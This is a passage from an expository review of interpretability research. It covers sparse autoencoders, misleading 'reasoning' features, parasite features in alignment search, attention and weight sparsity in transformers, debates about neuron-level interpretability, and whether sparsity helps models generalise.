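The form of sparsity also mattered. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty consistently failed to find interpretable units, while those that kept a fixed number of units active succeeded. One test on the English sentences ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how often its output was still valid. Without normalisation, the output was valid 92% of the time with a fixed number of active units and 0.3% of the time with the L1 penalty. Changing how the autoencoder normalised its inputs could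 also ruin the results.

### Reasoning, or the word "wait"?

A label may also be wrong about what activates a unit. To find features for reasoning, researchers often look for units that are more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", and a unit that detects these phrases would pass the test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens.

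Ma and colleagues first showed why sparsity might favour such cues. In their simplified model, the activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which lies along a single direction. The other varies between solutions and is spread over many directions.

Suppose both parts have a typical length of 1, and the varying part is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its typical size in each is 0.1. An L1 penalty that shrinks every value by 0.2, and sets smaller ones to zero, leaves the cue at 0.8. About 95% of the values in the varying part become zero, and only about 1% of its squared length remains. Ma and colleagues proved that, for a fixed penalty, this remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. This loss occurs even if the dictionary contains all the right directions.

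They then tested real autoencoders in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. In each, they selected the 100 units that best distinguished worked solutions from ordinary web text. For each unit, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into the web text and measured its activity. Between 45% and 90% of the units responded.

This range includes responses as weak as 0.2 standard deviations and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, both of which favour a positive finding. In the 14 combinations that make up the main results, between 23% and 66% of units had a large response (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Even by this stricter count, many supposed reasoning features largely detect particular words.

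Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the units that had not responded. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each unit detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the unit, and paraphrased solutions that should leave it inactive. None of the 248 met the definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

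The definition is demanding because it requires a single unit to respond to reasoning in any wording and to ignore similar text that contains no reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many units, which their tests would not detect. The results are therefore evidence against labelling individual units as "reasoning", but the autoencoder could still represent reasoning in some other way.

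In a small additional test, three of the units were amplified in Gemma-3-12B while it answered questions. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three units, respectively. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Amplifying a unit can thus change the output without improving the ability described by its label.

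### When an intervention creates its own effect

Even an intervention that changes the output as predicted can be misleading. The parasite feature described earlier linked a subject's gender to the form of a verb, although the model never used that link. Sutter and colleagues also found a case that a researcher could easily mistake for a discovery. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, and it plausibly has an internal feature for carrying the one.

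One can test for such a feature by copying its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into 27 + 64. The answer should fall from 91 to 81. The standard form of distributed alignment search finds no feature that reliably produces this change. Sutter and colleagues gave the search slightly more freedom by letting it stretch and skew two of the directions it had found, and the resulting feature passed the test.

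They then examined the plane formed by those two directions. Problems with carrying separated cleanly from problems without it along one direction, and moving along the perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. But in normal operation, all the problems lay in the part of the plane where the answer did not change. The intervention had pushed the activation out of that part by exploiting a difference that the model was not using to change the answer. For a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject and its verb, each sentence already lay in the part of the plane that produced its own verb form.

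Ablation supported the same conclusion. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8% when the researchers removed the plane, and averaged 99.12% when they removed random planes. The model therefore hardly needed this supposed carrying feature to add. Sutter and colleagues note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss is strong evidence but not proof.

Distributed alignment search got the best scores in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, but some of its advantage over sparse autoencoders could come from links that the search created. A parasite feature relies on real information about the input, so it could also work on new entities and prompts. The benchmark's versions of the search had less freedom than the one that found the carrying feature, but Sutter and colleagues proved that even such restricted searches can find parasite features under stricter conditions. Nobody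 has measured how much of the advantage comes from such links.

Sutter and colleagues only speculate that sparse autoencoders have the same problem, for instance if one unit merges a direction that responds to the input with another that controls the output. The evidence for SHIFT is less vulnerable because SHIFT removes units instead of copying values between runs. Removing a unit that the classifier does not use would not have reduced the classifier's dependence on gender.

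### Building causal tests into training

An autoencoder's usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so it has no reason to prefer units that affect the output. Menon and colleagues added a third term that does. It takes two words from the same sentence whose unit values, l₁ and l₂, are similar. Let g be the rest of the model, which turns unit values into scores for the next word. The new term penalises the squared difference between

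g(t l₁ + (1 − t) l₂) and t g(l₁) + (1 − t) g(l₂),

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. In other words, moving the units halfway from one word's values to the other's should move the output halfway as well.

With this term, the units for some parts of speech had the expected effects. In the artificial English, only a noun can follow an adjective, and changing the adjective unit now changed how often nouns appeared. Strong interventions also made many sentences ungrammatical.

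The new term has its own bias. With it, the method produced units for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and found no features for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues explain that the term favours nearly linear effects. What can follow an adjective is always the same, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The model needs attention to determine the noun's role, and attention is far from linear. The method therefore favours associations that do not depend on context, which are the easiest to learn.

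A different approach starts from the model's behaviour. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, assume that a few hidden concepts determine how a model responds, and that changing a single concept can be enough to change the response. In their example, a model judges from a biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. This gives four kinds of behaviour:

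| Occupation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High income | very likely yes | very likely yes |
| Medium income | more likely yes | less likely yes |
| Low income | very likely no | very likely no |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row requires changing the occupation, while moving within the middle row requires changing only the gender. Goyal and colleagues train a small layer on top of the language model to predict the kind of behaviour, and require that, for each pair of behaviours, some examples differ in only one of the layer's numbers. This is again a form of sparsity, but it limits how many concepts change between behaviours rather than how many are active at once.

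The method recovers each concept up to order and scale if the concepts affect the log-probabilities of the behaviours linearly and each concept is all that is needed to explain the difference between some pair of behaviours. With linearity alone, a recovered concept could still be a mixture of gender and occupation.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on real biographies from Bias in Bios. They simulated the answers so that they knew the true concepts. They used a score that is 1 if each learned number reflects only one concept. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.86. For public sparse autoencoders with 32,000 units, the two units that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49. Even when they used the true labels to choose the best unit for each concept, the highest score was 0.76.

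The comparison favours their method, as they acknowledge, because the autoencoders were not trained to predict this behaviour. The simulated answers were also designed to meet the method's assumptions. In another test, on real refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, the two learned numbers seemed to represent harmfulness and topic, but there was no known answer to compare them with.

Calling the method "causal" also assumes that the features it learns produce the language model's behaviour, when some may only predict it. Training searches for pairs of examples that differ in one concept and lead to different behaviour, but it does not change that concept inside the model to see whether the behaviour changes. Goyal and colleagues leave such steering to future work.

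## What changes when a language model is itself trained to be sparse?

A sparse autoencoder describes a language model that has already been trained. It doesn't make the model's own computation any simpler, and it may introduce errors into the description. Some researchers therefore make the language model itself sparse, either by removing most of its attention connections or by setting most of its weights to zero.

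### A gate for every pair of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With softmax attention, each token takes in at least a little information from every earlier one. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took already trained models and trained them further to use as few of these connections as possible.

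They gave each pair of tokens a gate. The gate that lets token i receive information from token j is open with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ),

where qᵢ is the query of the receiving token, kⱼ is the key of the other token, and σ is the sigmoid function. An open gate passes on the usual softmax weight, and a closed gate replaces it with zero. The weights don't have to add up to 1, as they do in sparsemax, so a token can also receive nothing at all.

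The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities. If three pairs of tokens have dot products of 3, 0 and −4, their gates are open with probabilities 0.95, 0.50 and 0.02, and the expected number is 1.47. Unlike L0, this sum changes smoothly, so gradient-based training can reduce it.

Draye and colleagues did not want to guess how strong the penalty should be. They set a target τ for the prediction loss L instead. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training minimises

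(expected number of open gates) + λ(L − τ)

and keeps adjusting λ. While the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy counts for more. Once the loss falls below the target, λ falls and training closes more gates. The relative strength of the penalty therefore grows until the model has no accuracy to spare.

They applied the method to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

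| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open gates after training | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one processor | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. An increase of 0.02 in the loss lowers the typical probability of the right next token by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 by about 4%. In a text of 64 tokens, a typical attention head in the sparse GPT-2 has fewer than ten open gates, compared with about 2,000 connections in the original head.

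Softmax attention evidently contains a lot of redundancy. But the target also preserves spurious features that help predict the next token in the training text, because closing the gate on them raises the loss.

### What the smaller circuits look like

Two-digit addition shows the effect most clearly. Draye and colleagues trained two toy models on this task, each with four layers and one attention head per layer. The first used ordinary attention, and the second added gates and a fixed penalty. Both added correctly. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread over nearly all positions. In the sparse model, each digit of the answer first attended to the two digits above it in the sum, then in the next layer to the carried digit, but only if there was one. For example, the tens digit of the answer depends on the 2, the 6 and the carried 1 in 27 + 64, but only on the 2 and the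 6 in 21 + 64.

Because the penalty applies to every layer, it also limits how much words mix in the internal states, which sparse attention in a single final layer could not do.

To measure circuits in the large models, the researchers ranked the attention heads by their effect on the answer and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They did the same for single connections between tokens. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. To repeat a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 used 9 heads, while the original used 61. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

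The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in connections. A model with over 99% of its gates closed has few connections left to include in a circuit, so a large drop in their number is partly automatic. For each model, the researchers also reported whichever of two ablation methods gave the smaller circuit.

The sparse circuits do not explain the original model. Only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2, and the overlap between individual connections was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. Anyone who wants the clearer explanation therefore has to use the retrained model. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

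### Setting most weights to zero

Gates leave the rest of the network dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained new models from scratch on Python code, with sparse weights throughout. They limited the number of non-zero weights (an L0 limit) by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and setting the others to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100% and fell gradually over the first half of training, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

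With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading one concept over many neurons takes up more of these limited weights, and so does using one neuron for many concepts.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a task loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right answer) with all other nodes frozen at their average values. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

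These small circuits were sufficient, because the model could still do the task with everything else frozen. They were also necessary, because performance on the task collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Nobody has yet scaled the approach beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

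### From a quotation mark to its partner

One of these circuits is small enough to follow from beginning to end. In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for this rule has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, turns the opening token into two signals. One detects a quotation mark of either kind. The other records the kind, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the point where the string has to end, the head's query is always positive, so it attends to the token with the quotation mark and copies the value found there:

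| Earlier token | Key (is it a quotation mark?) | Value (which kind?) | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | positive | positive | favours a double mark |
| Opening single mark | positive | negative | favours a single mark |

This circuit is a complete association between a token and a concept, and each step has a causal role in the model. The kind of opening mark also has a causal role outside the model, because changing it changes the correct closing mark. We know this from the rules of Python, not from the size of the circuit.

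Gao and colleagues then tested whether a dense model represents the kind of quotation mark in a similar way to the sparse one. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the signal from "double" to "single", then translated this change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The researchers describe the work on bridges as preliminary.

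### A small circuit that counts the wrong thing

In another task, the model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one, and a list within a list needs two. The circuit for this task detects opening brackets and averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model writes two closing brackets.

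The average measures how dense the brackets are, which is different from how deeply the list is nested. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. The following numbers are invented, but the errors are of the two kinds that Gao and colleagues found:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
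| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

Bracket density is a spurious feature. It accompanies nesting in short, tidy programs, but adding items to a list lowers the density without changing how many brackets the list needs. In Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram, this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, so it is even smaller than the one for quotation marks. A correct count would also have to subtract closed brackets and skip comments. That would probably take more connections, which may be why the model relies on density instead.

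Sparsity is not the only reason for the mistake, since dense models of similar ability also made it on long lists. But sparsity helped diagnose it. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict which inputs would cause errors, and the unpruned model then made those errors. The circuit therefore faithfully described the wrong rule that the model had learned.

### Is the small circuit really the model's own?

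Searching for the smallest circuit can also go wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The sparse models' circuits were clearly smaller on two tasks involving names and pronouns, but on a third task, about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

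Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. No model had learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Some circuits can therefore arise from the choice of what to delete.

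A second experiment used sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. In all the examples that guided the search, the two people had different genders, so two rules fit equally well: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it must have used mainly the first rule. Yet many of the circuits from the 77 successful searches gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, as the second rule would.

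The search made the same kind of error as a model that learns a spurious feature, but the error was about causes inside the model rather than causes in the world.

Drori traces part of the problem to normalisation, a step that rescales the activations before the final prediction. Deleting nodes makes the activations smaller, so normalisation amplifies whatever remains. A node with a tiny influence in the full model can then determine the answer alone. Holding the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger but did not reliably fix the errors on same-gender sentences.

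These results are evidence against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero. This gave smaller circuits than using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison of sparse and dense models with a search that rewards faithfulness as well as small size. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

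### Can a person understand a single weight?

Researchers can also examine weights one at a time, without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for two sparse and two dense models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed in a large body of text, and asked a language model to describe those places. Each description was a short program, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

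A good description has to pass two checks. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. The researchers first restore the weight only where the description applies, and the loss falls by 0.00036, which undoes 90% of the increase. Then they restore it only where the description does not apply, which undoes 5%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 5%, so it is 90%. A weight passes if its score is at least 75% and the description covers no more than half of the text.

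The language model wrote about 100 descriptions for each weight, and the researchers kept the best one. With so many attempts, a description can fit by luck, so they tested it again on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a reliably high average:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
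| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows that plausible descriptions are easy to find even for a dense model. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. Between those two, sparsity raised the strict rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The other two models differ in training data as well as sparsity, since one was trained on Python code and the other on general text.

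Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a clear function that the short programs could not express, such as responding to any mention of a person. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed.

The test also gives more detail than a label on a neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect numbers, but some of its nine incoming weights responded to one-digit numbers and others to numbers of two or three digits. A passing score shows when a weight matters, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it does not show what the weight computes.

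### Do dense models need this repair?

Training a new sparse model to learn about an existing dense one takes a lot of compute. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the dense model's weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and the researchers can remove it to see what changes.

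Yan and colleagues chose A and B so that the outputs stayed close to the originals on a small sample of real activations. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer through sparse features. The method also needed less than 1% as much data as transcoders. Yan and colleagues applied it to one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 they replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once, but this required training the non-zero entries further.

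In October 2026, Cammarata took the more radical view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original neurons were readable all along and that researchers had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share.

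Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Newer models and better tools account for some of the difference, but the count also depends on what qualifies as one job. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata counts this as one job that grew, but it might count as two under a stricter definition.

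Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages preliminary. In objections reported by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from the neurons of ordinary feed-forward layers are as sparse as those built from autoencoder units. This conflicts with the earlier result of Marks and colleagues, whose circuits needed far more neurons than autoencoder units, although they counted each uninterpreted error term as a single node.

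In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to represent two unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

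In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the activations steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The effects of these neurons therefore match their descriptions at least some of the time, unlike those of the readable units in Menon and colleagues' artificial languages.

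A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be an inappropriate basis for a model's decision. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. If a classifier of film reviews relied on this neuron, a person could quickly see what the classifier was using, but the film's title would still be irrelevant to the reviewer's verdict.

The number of neurons also matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) treat it as one sign of interpretability that few neurons matter at a time. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), they tested this in a single model by keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. The loss rose by only 2.9%, but 320 neurons per layer is still far more than a person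 can easily read. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold.

Readable neurons also leave the connections between them unexplained. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes large weights between features that are never active together. Such weights can arise because a dense model sends many features through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Anyone who read these weights as word–concept associations would list links that the model never uses. Weight-sparse training leaves much less room for such links, so it could be useful even if Cammarata is right about the neurons.

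## Does sparsity help models on unfamiliar data?

Weight-sparse training can make a model's links easier to read. According to the sparsity hypothesis, it should also help the model perform well on unfamiliar data. If a model keeps only the links that determine the right answer, it should still work when the features that used to accompany the answer change or disappear.

A good test of whether sparsity helps on unfamiliar data needs test data that differ from the training data in a relevant way, and a comparison model that differs from the sparse one only in its sparsity. Spilsbury and Ilin met both conditions when they tested their scoring module on new combinations of colour and type, with and without the sparsity penalty. Later experiments on simulated physics and video games come close to meeting them. Those on language usually lack either the difference in data or the sparsity.

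### Removing objects that do not matter

A world model predicts how a scene will change from one moment to the next. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, built one from a Transformer in which each token stands for an object instead of a word. They wanted its attention to show which objects influence which at a given moment. Two billiard balls, for example, affect each other only when they collide.

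Earlier researchers tried to find such influences by keeping only the ordinary attention weights above a threshold. Lei and colleagues argue that this can fail. Suppose the path of a red ball depends only on the cue ball. An ordinary attention model can predict the path as long as it gives the cue ball some weight, even if it gives another ball more. If the cue ball has a weight of 0.2 and a ball at the far end of the table has 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 would miss the cue ball's influence and count the far ball as an influence instead.

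SPARTAN instead uses on–off gates, like those Draye and colleagues later put into language models, and penalizes open ones. An open gate to the distant ball adds to the penalty without improving the prediction, but the prediction gets much worse if the gate to the cue ball is closed. The model with the lowest loss should therefore have only the link to the cue ball. This argument fails if an irrelevant object correlates with several causes, as the river gauge did.

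In a Transformer with several layers, information can also travel indirectly. If object 2 receives information from object 1 in the first layer, and object 3 receives it from object 2 in the second, object 1 can influence object 3 without a direct connection. SPARTAN therefore penalises the number of paths between objects. If A¹ and A² are the tables of open gates in two layers, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, the numbers of paths are the entries of

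(A² + I)(A¹ + I) = A²A¹ + A² + A¹ + I.

The term A²A¹ counts the two-step paths, and A² and A¹ count the direct ones. I is the identity matrix, which represents each object's access to its own earlier state.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on a version of the video game Pong, on a physics simulation called CREATE with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recorded road traffic. In the two simulations they knew the true causal links. For the traffic scenes they used links that people had marked, which they describe as subjective. The table shows how far each model's links were from these references, measured by the number of links that would have to change:

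| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed set of links for all moments | 5.42 | 8.77 | not tested |

The ordinary Transformer did worse even though the researchers used the right answers to choose its threshold. SPARTAN's predictions were slightly more accurate than the Transformer's in the simulations and almost as accurate in traffic.

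Next, they removed objects that had no causal effect on the prediction and measured how much the prediction error changed. In traffic, the ordinary Transformer's error changed by 32.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 22% by adding altered scenes to the training data, and SPARTAN's error changed by less than that. The model with fixed links did well in Pong, where nearly the same links hold all the time, but its error changed by 73.6% in CREATE. SPARTAN and the ordinary Transformer differ mainly in the gates and the penalty, so comparing them tests the effect of sparsity fairly directly.

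In another test, the researchers changed the rules of the simulations, such as the strength of gravity, and gave each model five example sequences from the altered simulations. SPARTAN adapted best, including to combinations of changes that were not in its training data. The role of sparsity is less clear here, because SPARTAN adapted by adjusting a single vector that describes the change, while the ordinary Transformer had to retrain its weights. Adjusting one vector may need less data than retraining.

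SPARTAN also used information that a language model would not have. In the simulations, the researchers used the true outline of each object to give it a separate token, much as BabyAI supplies colour and type separately. They have not proved when the method finds the right links, and they expect it to struggle with entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

### New levels of a game

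*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) adapts SPARTAN's gates for agents that play Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. The levels of a game share rules but differ in layout, colours and background. For each game, the agents trained on 200 levels and then played 100 new ones. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

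Their penalty is the squared difference between the share of paths that are open and a target of 5%, so it does not make the number of open paths as small as possible.

Horsch and colleagues point out that when a model hides irrelevant parts of its input, the part that decides what to hide must also work on unfamiliar levels. If that decision depends on the whole image, a new background can change it. Each of their gates depends on only two tokens, so in the first attention layer most of the image cannot affect a given gate. For comparison, they tested an agent with ordinary attention that learned to hide individual pixels. It did better on new levels than ordinary attention alone in only four of ten games.

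They expected sparsity to help most in games where the next move depends on a small part of the screen. In dodgeball, the agent mainly has to react to nearby walls, enemies and balls. In maze, it needs to know almost the whole layout to find the way. The average scores were:

| Game | Attention | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | ordinary | 5.33 | 3.85 |
| Dodgeball | sparse | 13.24 | 10.95 |
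| Maze | ordinary | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Maze | sparse | 9.77 | 5.41 |

On new levels, sparsity nearly tripled the score in dodgeball and raised it by about a tenth in maze, as the researchers had predicted. But the sparse agents also did much better on the training levels. Sparsity raised the training score in nine of the ten games and widened the gap between training and new levels in eight of them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the game better within the fixed training time, rather than from ignoring features that change between levels.

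In maze, the sparse agent gained 4.0 points on the training levels but only 0.5 on new ones, so most of the gain did not carry over. Dodgeball is better evidence for the hypothesis, because there the sparse agent kept 83% of its training score on new levels, compared with 72% for ordinary attention.

The attention maps suggest a reason. In dodgeball, sparse attention stayed close to the agent, while ordinary attention also covered distant enemies and parts of the layout, which could help an agent recognise a particular training level. But attention maps are weak evidence of what a decision depends on, and the researchers did not test whether changing a planted spurious feature would change the agent's moves.

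These results and those of Lei and colleagues come from game-playing agents and world models whose tokens stand for objects or parts of an image. None of the tests involves language models or words.

### A gain on the same kind of text

In *Crisp Attention*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) claim a similar benefit for language. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In each attention head, their method discards the lowest attention scores before applying softmax, so the remaining words share all the weight. The ordinary model was 90.62% accurate. Discarding 60% of the scores gave 91.35%, and two ways of discarding 80% gave 91.23% and 91.59%.

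They argue that sparsity improves generalisation by preventing the model from relying on spurious correlations. However, they measured accuracy on validation sentences from the same collection as the training sentences. A word that happens to appear with praise in the training sentences will usually do so in the validation sentences too, so relying on it would not lower the model's validation accuracy.

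The result therefore shows at most that sparsity reduced overfitting. Even this is uncertain, because they report only one accuracy for each version and no repeated runs. The two versions that discard 80% of the scores differ by 0.36 points, more than a third of the largest gain. Testing the claim about spurious correlations would require a planted clue that becomes misleading, like the punctuation that Chang and colleagues added to film reviews.

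### Telling a model which words are causal

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, trained language models on data that deliberately included misleading clues. The models had to predict a person's risk of lung cancer from a list of attributes with numerical values. In this invented task, some attributes determine the risk and others merely vary in proportion to them. For instance, clothing size follows weight in the training data but has no effect on the risk. The researchers tested the models on data where this relation held and on data where they had removed it.

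Their method, Causal Attention Tuning, does not leave the model to discover the causal words. People mark the causal relations in a few examples, a second language model marks the rest in the same way, and an extra training term directs attention to the marked words. At each position where causal words matter, this term is

max(0, α − C/N),

where C is the average attention to the causal words and N is the average attention to the other words. If α is 0.2, C is 0.01 and N is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 and the penalty is also 0.1. The penalty disappears once the ratio reaches α. The other words may keep their weight, so the method does not make attention sparse.

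Llama 3.1 8B was tested on a simple task and a harder one. Random guessing would be right about half the time on the simple task. The harder task has more attributes and requires a number between 0 and 100 as the answer.

| Task and amount of training data | Relation holds, ordinary training | Relation holds, with CAT | Relation removed, ordinary training | Relation removed, with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
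| Simple, small | 90.50% | 94.00% | 86.25% | 89.00% |
| Simple, medium | 93.25% | 93.50% | 64.50% | 90.50% |
| Simple, large | 96.00% | 96.75% | 88.25% | 89.25% |
| Harder | 57.80% | 61.40% | 49.60% | 58.50% |

Accuracy on familiar data can mislead. When the training set grew from small to medium, the ordinary model's accuracy rose by almost 3 points on familiar data, where the relation held, but fell by almost 22 points where it did not. Someone who looked only at the familiar data, as Gandhi and Gandhi did, would have seen an improvement.

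CAT's largest gain for Llama, 26 points, depends on this one poor result. With less or more data, its gain on the simple task was only 1 to 3 points. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained even more on the harder task without the relation, rising from 25.4% to 55.9% when the researchers trained all its weights. Across all the models and tasks, CAT added an average of 7.6 points when the relation was gone and 4.0 points when it held. On ordinary arithmetic and reasoning problems, with no planted clue, the average gain was 1.6 points. Directing more and more attention to the marked words eventually made performance worse.

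The experiment shows that a language model can become more robust if its attention goes to the right words. But people had to identify those words, as they did in SHIFT. Han and colleagues also warn that the labels can introduce biases that were not in the data, and that someone could do this deliberately.

### Removing attributes by name

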